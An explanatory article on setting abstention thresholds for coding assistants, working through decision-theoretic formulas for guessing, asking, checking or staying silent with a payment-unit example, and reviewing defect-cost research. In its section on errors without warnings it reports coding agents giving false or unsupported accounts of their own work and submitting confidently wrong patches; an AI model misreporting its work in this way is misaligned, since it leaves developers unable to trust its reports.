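# When a coding assistant should decline to guess: setting abstention thresholds when errors are costly later

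## What it means for a coding assistant to abstain

A coding assistant is a program that writes or changes software at a developer's request. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Requests almost never specify everything the finished code depends on. A developer who asks for a checkout page usually hasn't said what should happen when a card fails, or what number format the existing payment code accepts. The assistant can fill in each missing detail with its most likely guess, or it can abstain, which means not committing to an answer, by staying silent, leaving a marked gap, asking a question or declining to change the code.

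Abstention is older than language models. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) wrote that prediction with a "reject option" was about 60 years old. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into fixed categories and can abstain only by outputting "don't know". Language models can abstain in more ways. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the research, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query but also describes a spectrum, including partial cases in which a model declines and still offers a supposition. Code adds a complication because other people and programs keep using the answer long after the exchange is over.

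### Inline completion, chat and agents

Inline completion suggests code while the programmer types. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot waited for a pause in the typing, then showed a snippet of grey "ghost text" at the cursor, which the programmer could accept with a keystroke or reject by typing on (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *When to Show a Suggestion?*, 2023). A guess here is the next stretch of code, and the programmer judges it almost at once. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) reports that programmers spent a mean of 15 seconds and a median of 6.5 checking each suggestion, including any checking they did after accepting it.

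In chat, the developer asks a question or describes a change, and the assistant replies with an explanation or a block of code. The assistant is now guessing at a whole answer, and also at what the developer meant.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, describes how an agent usually handles a failing test. The agent finds the test, reads the related code, edits it, runs the tests and revises its changes if they still fail. The developer then reviews the result and decides what to keep. GitHub similarly uses "agentic" for features that can run without direct supervision, although these typically need a person's approval for sensitive steps such as merging a pull request (a proposed set of changes awaiting review). It classes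 chat and inline suggestions as "assistive", for use while a person works on the task.

A coding agent may guess when nobody is watching, and its next steps build on that guess. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped was only about 45 seconds. But the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, which is enough time to make many edits based on an early wrong assumption.

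### What each form of abstention costs

When a coding assistant stays silent, the developer loses whatever benefit a good suggestion would have brought, which is sometimes none. Mozannar and colleagues reasoned that a suggestion is worth showing only if checking and editing it takes less time than writing the code unaided. From records of 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers, they calculated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of them, and that programmers would have rejected 95% of those hidden. When the assistant is silent, the developer also cannot tell whether it is unsure or slow, and gets no help with the parts of the code it was sure about.

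A coding assistant can abstain on part of a suggestion by leaving a marked gap there and writing the rest. In *From Guessing to Placeholding*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained completion models to write the predictable code and put a placeholder wherever the context doesn't determine what comes next. The developer jumps to the placeholder and fills it in. In 61% of the 3 million real interactions they started from, programmers either edited the suggestion after accepting it or rejected it even though it was more than 80% similar to what they went on to write. Many of these suggestions seem to have been right except in a few places. Zhu and colleagues assume that typing the missing code takes less effort than noticing a wrong piece, deleting it and replacing it, but they concede that when a guess is only a typo away from correct, fixing it may be quicker than typing from scratch.

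A question interrupts the developer, who then has to take time to understand and answer it. How much the answer helps depends on the question. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, lists generic queries as a common failure, such as asking for "more details" without saying which. These interrupt the developer without resolving the ambiguity. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for Claude Code to stop was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), compared with 13% for clarifying a vague request and 12% for asking for missing credentials or access. The company adds that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

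Clarifying questions may also lead people to check the result less carefully without noticing. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before making a recommendation. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement in the brief. They were also more likely to accept a violation in the part of the decision that a question had covered than one elsewhere. Nobody in the experiment wrote code, so the finding may not apply to coding assistants. If it does, a developer who has just answered a question about payments will review the payment code less carefully.

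Declining to edit applies mostly to agents. The agent reads the task, concludes that it should change nothing, and leaves the files alone. The obvious case is a report of a bug that someone has already fixed, and *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) builds a set of tests around it. A correct refusal takes a few minutes of the developer's time, but if the agent is wrong, the bug remains and the developer may believe there is nothing to fix.

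The last form is borderline, because the assistant writes the code but states its doubt in a comment, a highlighted line, or a sentence in the summary saying that the change rests on an unconfirmed assumption. The developer has to read the warning and check the code, which is worthwhile only if the warning is in the right place. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting on 30 programmers. One marked the tokens (the small units of text that a model produces) to which the model had given the lowest probability. This was no better than no highlighting, perhaps because a low probability often means only that there were many good options, as with the name of a new variable. The other marked the tokens that programmers were predicted to be most likely to change, and it made people faster. This was close to a best case,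 though, because the predictions came from watching nine other programmers correct the same code.

### Cents or euros

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to finish the checkout page of an online shop. The last step passes the order total to an existing payment function, and the assistant cannot tell whether the function takes cents or whole euros.

The function could plausibly take an amount in either euros or cents. The payment company Stripe requires amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so 1000 means 10 US dollars (*Supported currencies*). Square's *Working with Monetary Amounts* gives the same rule for euros, where 100 means one euro. For Stripe, 10 means 10 yen, because the yen has no smaller unit, but an amount in Icelandic krónur must end in two zeros that no longer represent anything. A shop's own payment function may also take whole euros and convert them to cents before calling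 such a service, so knowing Stripe's rule is not enough to determine which unit this function takes. Passing euros to a function that takes cents charges the customer a hundredth of the price, while the opposite mistake charges a hundred times the price.

If the assistant guesses wrong, the best outcome is that a test catches the error early. A test that places an order and compares the charge with the price would fail within a minute or so, before anything else depends on the line. A test that doesn't check the amount may miss the error, depending on the order it uses. Stripe's minimum charge for a business that settles in euros is €0.50, so a 20-euro order sent as "20" is read as 20 cents and returns an error, but an 80-euro order sent as "80" goes through as a valid payment of 80 cents, and the test passes.

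In a worse case, a second developer, or the same agent an hour later, writes the code for refunds and copies the mistaken convention from the checkout page. Someone else notices that the sales report is off by a factor of a hundred and corrects for it inside the report. Fixing the original mistake still takes one line, but the fix now breaks the report, and someone has to find every other place that relies on the wrong unit.

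If the mistake reaches customers, the shop must issue refunds or lose money it will never collect, answer complaints and correct accounts, and hardly any of that work is programming. People who have studied project records disagree about how much more late discovery costs on average, but they agree that it can cost more, as it does in this case.

### Confidence, threshold and the rest of the vocabulary

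Confidence is the estimated probability that the assistant's answer is correct, for example 0.7 that the payment function takes amounts in cents. The threshold is the confidence below which the assistant abstains. The harm from a wrong answer and the harm from not answering determine where it should be set.

Coverage is the share of requests the assistant answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. An assistant that receives 100 requests, answers 60 and gets 3 of those wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%. Raising the threshold normally lowers both. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested an image classifier that mislabeled about 6.5% of pictures when it had to label every one. When they let it abstain on roughly a fifth, its error rate on the rest fell below 1%.

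An abstention threshold works only if the confidence scores are informative, through calibration, ranking, or both. Scores are calibrated when they match how often answers are correct, so about 70% of the answers given at 0.7 should be right. Scores rank answers well when correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers.

An assistant can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and vice versa. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to hold back. An assistant that gives 0.99 to all its correct answers and 0.95 to all its wrong ones is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.97 would remove every error. Geifman and El-Yaniv needed only ranking because they had labelled examples on which to test thresholds. A team that has no such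 examples and computes its threshold from costs also needs calibration.

### Errors with and without a warning

The earlier wrong guess about cents could come with or without a comment warning that nobody has confirmed the unit. The code is the same either way. *ClarEval* calls the version without the comment a "silent failure", in which the agent ignores the ambiguity and writes code for the most likely interpretation.

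*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) uses a similar name, "silent semantic failure", for something narrower. Mehta had agents attempt each of 50 repair tasks five times. On 19 of the tasks, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 submitted a plausible patch in every run, and every patch failed the project's tests. The wrong patches for a given task also tended to resemble one another, so a developer who reran the agent to check its answer would have been wrongly reassured.

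The hypothesis is that errors without a warning survive longer, because the reader has less reason to check them, and so more of them reach other modules or customers. Several findings support this. Developers who delegate a task often have only the agent's own account of what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 such accounts from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent reported that its change ensured certain database tables would exist. The routine it relied on discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the problem surfaced only because the user restarted the server and saw the same errors again.

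Ordinary reading doesn't reliably make up for a missing warning either. Only 25% of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reported thoroughly reading every line of AI-generated code before running it, and nearly all had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Careful reading has limits too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged machine-written statements about what a piece of code does. They correctly judged 74% of the true statements and 49% of the false ones, and felt about equally sure in both cases. Poor explanations alongside the statements lowered their accuracy and raised their confidence.

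Visible doubt seems to change what reviewers do, or at least what they say they do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. When some uncertainty remained, 43.9% reported blocking approval of an AI-authored pull request, against 19.4% for a human-authored one. These figures concern the reviewer's own doubt, so it is a guess, though a natural one, that doubt stated by the assistant would have the same effect. If it did, warnings on correct code would delay that code too.

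None of this work follows an error from when an assistant makes it to when someone finds it, with and without a warning. The hypothesis could matter little in a project with thorough tests, since a test fails on the wrong unit with or without a comment beside it. Warnings could also stop working if they are overused. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, cautions that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to confirm automatically, and users might well learn to ignore warnings that appear on every change.

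The same document says that when a request is unclear, the assistant should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask where appropriate. In agentic work, it should be more cautious, to limit the irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. So the assistant should be more confident before guessing when a wrong guess would do more harm, but the rule doesn't specify how much more. If 0.7 is enough for a line that a test will check within a minute, a designer still has to decide how much confidence to require for a line that will charge customers tonight.

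## Decision theory: how the threshold follows from the cost of an error

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers building classifiers faced a simpler version of this problem when they had to decide whether to put an uncertain input in its most likely category or reject it. Chow described the best rule for that choice in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee et al., 2021) gives the rule in its usual modern form. A correct classification costs nothing, an error costs 1, and a rejection costs c, which is less than 0.5. If the likeliest category has probability p, choosing it has an error probability of 1 − p, and therefore an expected cost (the average over many similar cases) of 1 − p. Rejecting always costs c, so the classifier should choose the category when 1 − p is less than c, which means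 when p is greater than 1 − c. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8.

The classifier only needs to estimate p well enough to put it on the right side of the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that once p is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Estimates do sometimes fall on the wrong side, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors. For now, assume that p is correct.

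### Adding what a correct guess saves

In Chow's rule, the best possible outcome is to lose nothing. A coding assistant can do better than that, because a correct guess saves the developer work. Call this saving the gain, g. Call the average total cost of a wrong guess the loss, L, and the cost of abstaining a. All of them are in minutes, compared with the developer doing the work alone. The expected value of guessing is

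p × g − (1 − p) × L

and the value of abstaining is −a. Guessing is better when

p × g − (1 − p) × L > −a.

Multiplying out the bracket and moving L to the other side gives p × (g + L) > L − a. So the assistant should guess when

p > (L − a) / (L + g).

Setting g to 0, L to 1 and a to c gives Chow's 1 − c again. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) relates the threshold to a ratio. Its numerator is how much more abstaining costs than a correct answer, and its denominator is how much more a wrong answer costs than a correct one. Here abstaining costs a, a correct answer costs −g and a wrong one costs L, so the ratio is (a + g)/(L + g), the highest chance of error at which guessing is at least as good as abstaining. Subtracting this from 1 gives the same threshold, (L − a)/(L + g).

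If abstaining causes no loss, a is 0 and the threshold is L/(L + g), so only the ratio of loss to gain matters. The threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, 83% when it is five times the gain, 91% at ten times and 99% at a hundred times. An assistant guessing at exactly 91% confidence is wrong about once in 11 guesses, compared with about once in 100 at 99%. If abstaining does cause a loss, the threshold is lower. If that loss is as large as the loss from a wrong guess, the threshold is zero and the assistant should always guess.

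Several published rules for language models are special cases of this formula. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests that give 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error, which makes the threshold t. Zhu and colleagues assign no penalty to correct code, a penalty of C_HC to a wrong guess and a penalty of C_PC to a placeholder, so the model should guess only when its confidence exceeds 1 − C_PC/C_HC. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified example from the code editor Cursor, where rewards of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence give a threshold of 25%.

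A threshold of 25% can make sense for inline completion. Mozannar and colleagues worked out how likely a suggestion must be to be accepted before it is worth showing, based on the programmer's time. Every suggestion takes time to check, plus any time spent waiting for it to appear. If it is accepted, it saves the difference between the time to write the code and the time to edit the suggestion. The threshold is the checking and waiting time divided by that difference. If a check takes 15 seconds, there is no wait, and editing the suggestion takes a minute less than writing the code, the threshold is 25%.

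However, p here is the probability that the programmer accepts the suggestion, not that the suggestion is correct. If a programmer accepts a suggestion that passes an amount in euros to a function that takes cents, it counts as a success. The loss from a rejected suggestion is small because the programmer has caught it. Accepting a wrong suggestion can lead to a far larger loss, but the formula includes only the time spent editing.

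### What a wrong payment guess costs

Take the checkout page again, with illustrative figures. A correct guess about the payment unit saves the developer 10 minutes. What a wrong guess costs depends on when someone finds it:

| When someone finds the error | Share of wrong guesses | Cost of each, in minutes | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, in a test or review | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| After other code depends on it | 15% | 60 | 9 |
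| After it has charged customers | 5% | 600 | 30 |

The contributions add up to an L of 47 minutes. If silence is free, the threshold is 47/(47 + 10), or 82%.

A fifth of the errors (the escape rate, e) get past tests and review, and they account for 39 of the 47 minutes. The rarest group alone accounts for 30 minutes. A designer who looked only at the typical wrong guess, which costs 10 minutes, would set the threshold at 50%.

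The cost of the last group is also the hardest figure to estimate. Ten hours might cover a few refunds and apologies, but not a weekend's worth of orders charged at a hundredth of the correct price. If each of those errors costs 6,000 minutes instead of 600, L rises to 317 minutes and the threshold to 97%, even though the cost of the other 95% of wrong guesses hasn't changed. If a test could catch the whole last group immediately, L would fall to 17.5 minutes and the threshold to 64%.

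The thresholds above hold only if the developer loses nothing when the assistant abstains. If the developer loses 5 minutes waiting for a suggestion that never comes, the threshold drops from 82% to 74% in the case where an error does less harm.

### When the assistant can ask

A developer who has asked for a checkout page wants a checkout page, so silence is usually a poor alternative. Suppose that the assistant can ask about the unit instead, that the question costs the developer q minutes, and that the answer settles the matter. The assistant then writes the correct code, which is worth g − q. Guessing is better only when

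p × g − (1 − p) × L > g − q

which simplifies to

p > 1 − q / (g + L).

A wrong guess incurs the loss L and forfeits the gain g that the right answer would have brought, so the total loss is g + L. The expected loss from guessing, compared with knowing the answer, is therefore (1 − p) × (g + L), which decision theorists call the expected regret. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that any question could be worth.

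Suppose the question takes 3 minutes of the developer's time and the assistant is 90% sure that the function takes cents. If L is 47, guessing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 47, or 4.3 minutes. Asking is worth 10 − 3, or 7 minutes, and silence is worth nothing. The assistant should therefore ask, even though it is well above the 82% confidence at which guessing beats silence. It would have to be about 95% sure for guessing to beat asking. If L is 317, guessing loses 22.7 minutes on average, asking is still worth 7, and the assistant would have to be just over 99% sure for guessing to beat asking.

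Asking is worthwhile only if it is quick enough. At 90% confidence and an L of 47, the assistant should guess if asking would take more than 5.7 minutes. When L is 317, it should neither ask nor guess if asking would take more than 10 minutes, because the question would then take longer than the code saves.

In practice, one question rarely resolves all the uncertainty, and the agent often has several to choose from. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general method. For each possible answer to a question, the agent works out what it would do next and how well that would turn out. It averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is, then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. If the result isn't positive for any question, the agent acts without asking.

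Dong and colleagues compared this method with asking questions until confidence passed a fixed threshold. In one test, the same agent played a game of guessing animals, where a correct answer was worth 1 point, and diagnosed diseases, where it was worth 10. When each question deducted 0.01 points, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed threshold they tried. This gap makes sense because a single threshold requires the same confidence for guessing an animal as for diagnosing a disease. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions tested. However, none of the tests involved code, and the language model supplied its own probabilities.

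*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar comparison and offers one way to assign a value to q. A message carries no penalty up to a word limit, which is 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user. The penalty then rises steadily until the message reaches twice that limit. This measure is crude because even a four-word question can interrupt a developer at a bad moment.

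*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) observes that the answer to a question has no value as information unless it changes what the agent believes, what it has permission to do or how good its options are. If the assistant will call the payment function in the same way whatever the developer replies, it should not ask.

### Checking instead of asking

The assistant could also try to find the answer by reading the payment function's tests or placing an order in a test system. Suppose this costs 5 minutes, catches 95% of wrong guesses and never rejects a correct one, and that the assistant stays silent if it finds an error. At 90% confidence, 10% of guesses are wrong and one in twenty of those gets through, so the value of checking first is

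0.9 × 10 − 0.005 × L − 5.

The four options then compare as follows, in minutes gained or lost:

| Option at 90% confidence | L = 47 | L = 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 4.3 | −22.7 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 7 | 7 |
| Check first | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The check pays only in the costly case, and even there asking is better. It is most useful when nobody is around to answer.

When the error is less harmful, however, guessing only narrowly beats checking. The check would be better if the assistant were less than about 89% sure. And if the amount can only be in euros or cents, ruling out one would let the assistant write the correct code for the other instead of staying silent. That would raise the value of checking to 4.7 minutes, slightly more than guessing. The result also depends on who spends the 5 minutes, because a check that the agent runs while the developer does something else may take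 almost none of the developer's time.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that searches records for missing information without knowing whether it is there. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it is, and that each search finds it half the time if so. By the paper's formula, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. Each failure makes it more likely that the information isn't there, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

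### Act, ask or do nothing

An assistant may also be unsure whether the developer wants anything done. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analysed this problem for LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

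Horvitz first considered only acting and doing nothing. There are four possible outcomes, each with a value, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. The expected value of acting rises in a straight line with the probability that the user wants the action, and the expected value of doing nothing follows a different line. The lines cross at a threshold Horvitz called p*, above which the program should act. p* equals the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. This is L/(L + g) again, with the harm L and the benefit g both measured against doing nothing.

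Asking adds a third line. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but if the user wants the action, asking first is usually worse than doing it. So asking can be the best choice in the middle of the range, which gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and a higher one between asking and acting.

Suppose an agent has finished the checkout page and is considering whether to update the refund code, which the developer never mentioned. The change saves the developer 10 minutes if they want it. If they don't, they spend 20 minutes reviewing and undoing it. Asking first takes 3 minutes either way. The agent should leave the code alone if the chance that the developer wants the change is below 30%, ask if it is between 30% and 85%, and make the change if it is higher. If the agent couldn't ask, it should make the change only when the chance is above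 67%. If asking took more than about 6.7 minutes, it would never be worthwhile.

Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should then be higher. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help may be worse, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set the values of the outcomes or choose the two thresholds directly.

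The program could also give a less precise answer. If it couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is unsure, partly to avoid mistakes that are hard to undo. A coding assistant follows the same principle when it leaves a marked gap in code.

*Proactive Service Agents* adds that a fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs help is guaranteed to work only if the value of acting rises with that probability and everything else about the action stays the same or is properly averaged out. A single threshold for updating comments and updating refund calculations doesn't meet that condition, even if the developer is equally likely to want both.

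### Costs that nobody knows

The formulas need values for g, L and q, which people often don't have. Guan and colleagues write that the costs of errors are usually unknown in practice. Even small costs, such as the time a programmer spends checking a suggestion, are hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of checking time reached an R² of only 0.13 (1 would be a perfect prediction), hardly better than using the median time for every suggestion. They expected writing and editing times to be even harder to predict, so they predicted only whether the programmer would accept a suggestion and compared that prediction with a deliberately low threshold.

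Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, discuss what to do when the costs of errors and of abstaining are in different units, such as lost sales and a developer's time. A team can set a limit on selective risk and answer as many requests as possible within it, or fix the coverage it needs and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system answers when the expected loss on a request is below some cutoff and abstains when it is above.

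The cutoff for one answer differs from the target for all of them. A team that accepts a selective risk of 5% may let through some answers with a 10% chance of error, as long as safer answers keep the average at or below 5%.

As Horvitz notes, anyone who picks a threshold directly still implicitly assumes values for the outcomes. If abstaining loses nothing, a 95% threshold implies that a wrong guess loses 19 times as much as a correct one saves. For the payment code, that would be 190 minutes. The conversion is worth doing because it is often easier to judge whether 190 minutes is reasonable than whether 95% is.

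The costs also vary from one line of code to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting depends on the input, so each input has its own threshold. Zhu and colleagues say that the costs of placeholders and wrong guesses vary so much with context that no fixed threshold would work in practice. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each error penalty corresponds to a single confidence threshold, so a model trained with one fixed penalty is limited to one threshold.

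L can depend on the assistant's confidence, so it should be the average cost of errors made near the threshold, which may not be typical errors. If high-confidence errors look more plausible, more of them will get past review. An L averaged over all the assistant's errors would then be too low near the threshold.

The cost of asking changes too, particularly when one developer runs several agents. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents waiting for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Answering either question keeps the other agent waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately can always choose the best one to answer. They also find that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking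 sooner, because it can keep working until the answer comes. So an agent that knows only its own uncertainty can't calculate q, because q depends on what everyone else is doing.

### Wrong answers to questions

Wang and colleagues assume that the human's answer is correct, but a developer who didn't write the payment function may not remember which unit it takes and may answer anyway.

If the answer is right 95% of the time and the assistant follows it, asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × L − 3 minutes. The 5% chance of a wrong answer is enough to make asking the worse choice in both cases. When L is 47, asking is worth about 4.2 minutes, slightly less than guessing at 90% confidence. When L is 317, asking loses 9.4 minutes, so silence is better.

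The assistant can do better by treating the developer's answer as evidence, following it when it matches the assistant's own guess and writing nothing when the two conflict. If the developer's mistakes are independent of the assistant's, asking is worth 5.3 minutes in the case where an error wastes less time and 4.0 minutes in the case where it wastes more. Asking is then the best option again in both cases, so a designer should not have the assistant discard its own evidence as soon as someone replies. The advantage shrinks if the same misleading comment in the code has fooled both of them.

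### Errors with a common cause

The formulas treat each guess separately. They remain valid when errors are merely correlated, because expected losses add up either way. Correlation matters when one mistake increases the loss from others, or when a single question can prevent many mistakes.

Suppose the choice between euros and cents affects ten places in the code, and at each one a correct guess gains 10 minutes and a wrong guess loses 47. If the agent considers each place separately, it should guess rather than ask only when it is at least about 95% confident. But one 3-minute question settles all ten, so the calculation should compare 3 minutes with ten times the gain and loss, which raises the threshold to about 99.5%. An agent that decides line by line will ask too rarely about the assumptions that matter most, and when it does ask, it will repeat the same question ten times.

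A check can also fail for the same reason as the guess it tests. The 95% catch rate is believable for a test that someone wrote from the payment function's documentation, but much less so for one the assistant writes itself, since an assistant that wrongly treats the function as taking euros will write a test that expects euros. Running the agent again may not help either, as Mehta's repeated wrong patches show. If the check catches only half the errors, it is worth 1.7 minutes when L is 47 and loses 11.9 minutes when L is 317. At the 95% rate, the check was worth running only with the larger L, and at the 50% rate it is worse than silence in that case.

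### Changes that are hard to undo

The formulas also treat guessing as a single decision. If the developer can easily undo a change, the agent can guess now and ask later. Suppose it writes the checkout page on a separate branch, assumes cents, and asks before anyone merges the code. At 90% confidence, there is a 10% chance of redoing 10 minutes' work, so guessing first is worth about 6 minutes. Asking first is worth 7, but only if the developer answers immediately. If the agent would have to wait more than a minute for an answer, it is better to guess first.

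Making changes easier to undo also lowers L directly. Horvitz's principles include making the software easy to stop and limiting the harm from its poor guesses. If the shop runs the new checkout page in a test mode until someone has compared a few charges with their prices, an error that would have lost the shop 600 minutes might lose it 60. L then falls from 47 to 20, and the threshold for guessing over silence falls from 82% to 67%. At 90% confidence, guessing is now worth 7 minutes, the same as asking. A team whose assistant asks too many questions can therefore change its release process instead of its model.

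None of this is possible once the code has charged real customers or deleted data without a backup. An agent that abstains can still guess later, but it can't undo the charge or the deletion, so wrongly abstaining and wrongly guessing are not symmetrical mistakes. A model that allows only one decision leaves out the option to guess later and therefore undervalues waiting.

As the loss from the worst errors grows, the threshold approaches 100%. Averaging also gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 47,000 minutes the same weight as a certain loss of 47, although the first could close a small shop. In the payment example, L depends mostly on the errors that reach customers, and a shop that has never had one has no records of them to use in estimating L.

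## Project records: do defects cost more the later they are found?

A team without its own records can look at other people's records of late defects. The payment example's illustrative figures of 10, 60 and 600 minutes imply a late-to-early cost ratio (R) of 6 for errors that other code depended on and 60 for errors that reached customers. Software engineers have published real ratios since the 1970s, ranging from about 1 to more than 100.

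*Are delayed issues harder to resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) uses the name "delayed issue effect" for the claim that a defect costs much more to fix the longer it stays in the system. Published ratios often mix different kinds of cost. Repair effort is the time people spend finding the cause, changing the code and checking the change. Elapsed time is the number of days that pass, whether or not anyone is working on the defect. Damage is the harm to users and the business while the faulty code is running.

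The bug report might sit unread for two weeks while the shop charges 80 cents for 80-euro orders, before a developer corrects the payment line in ten minutes. The ten minutes are the repair effort and the two weeks are the elapsed time, but the damage depends on how many people ordered.

### Boehm's curve

The best-known figures come from the software economics researcher Barry Boehm, who first published them in 1976 and gave them their familiar form in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Menzies and colleagues recount that Boehm combined data on large systems from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. His chart shows how the cost of fixing a defect grows the later it is found, from requirements (deciding what the software should do) through design, coding and testing to everyday use. The cost rose about a hundredfold in the larger projects even before delivery, and more slowly in small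 ones.

Nobody can check the curve against the original data, because the four sources did not publish their data points. It is also unclear what they measured. Menzies and colleagues found cost reported as calendar time, effort or price, so a high point on the curve might reflect a long wait or a large travel bill rather than a difficult repair.

The usual explanation for the curve is that later work builds on the mistake. Steve McConnell, who writes books on programming practice, gave the example of changing a single sentence in a requirements document, which can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of documentation. The same thing happened on a small scale in the shop, where the refund code copied the wrong unit and the sales report compensated for it.

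Late repairs may also cost more because developers forget what they did. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a review of research on building and testing code each time someone submits a change, quotes an argument that developers who hear about a problem early can more easily connect it to the change that caused it. A mistake in a function that nothing else uses should stay cheap to fix for years if dependent code is what makes late repairs expensive, but should become more expensive if forgetting is the cause.

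Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) still put it first, but wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. They explained that they added "often" partly because the ratio for small, noncritical systems is more like 5 to 1. Even in large critical systems, good architecture can lower the ratio significantly by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules.

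Their example was a million-line missile defence system. Menzies and colleagues report that design changes in that project took only about twice the effort of code and test changes, and that the cost of code and test changes rose slowly over time. So the curve's author did not expect a ratio of 100 in every project. A small web shop should probably start with a ratio nearer 5, although a function that charges customers is critical.

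Other old figures disagree just as widely. A 2002 paper describes workshops where participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that defects in large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much to fix after delivery as early in the project. The same paper includes data from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where certain noncritical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it, a ratio of 1.25. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the NASA figure leaves out critical defects, which may be the ones that become expensive. But IBM and Toshiba did not supply the raw data, so we can't tell what a typical defect in their projects cost or whether a few very expensive ones produced the ratios.

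### Course notes from 1981

Another set of ratios is attributed to IBM. Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach* states that an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design will cost 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cites course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", dated 1981.

Laurent Bossavit, a former software developer, wrote *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, a book about how weakly supported claims become accepted facts in the profession, with a chapter on the history of the defect-cost curve. Bossavit researched the institute and concludes in *Rubric*, an online research note, that it was a corporate training programme in Los Angeles that was running by 1967 and had changed its name by 1982. Bossavit found no sign that it had collected the data itself, so an instructor may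 have been passing on figures from elsewhere. If there were any original project data, they date from 1981 at the latest.

Later writers made the source sound more authoritative than it was. In a second *Rubric* note, Bossavit describes a 2003 article that called the course notes a "monograph" and a 2006 web article that said the institute "has reported" the figures. The sentence in the web article is garbled, and read literally it means that errors are cheapest to fix during maintenance. Bossavit searched for part of that sentence and found about 130 matches on the web and nine in scholarly articles, which suggests that many people citing the ratios had not thought much about them.

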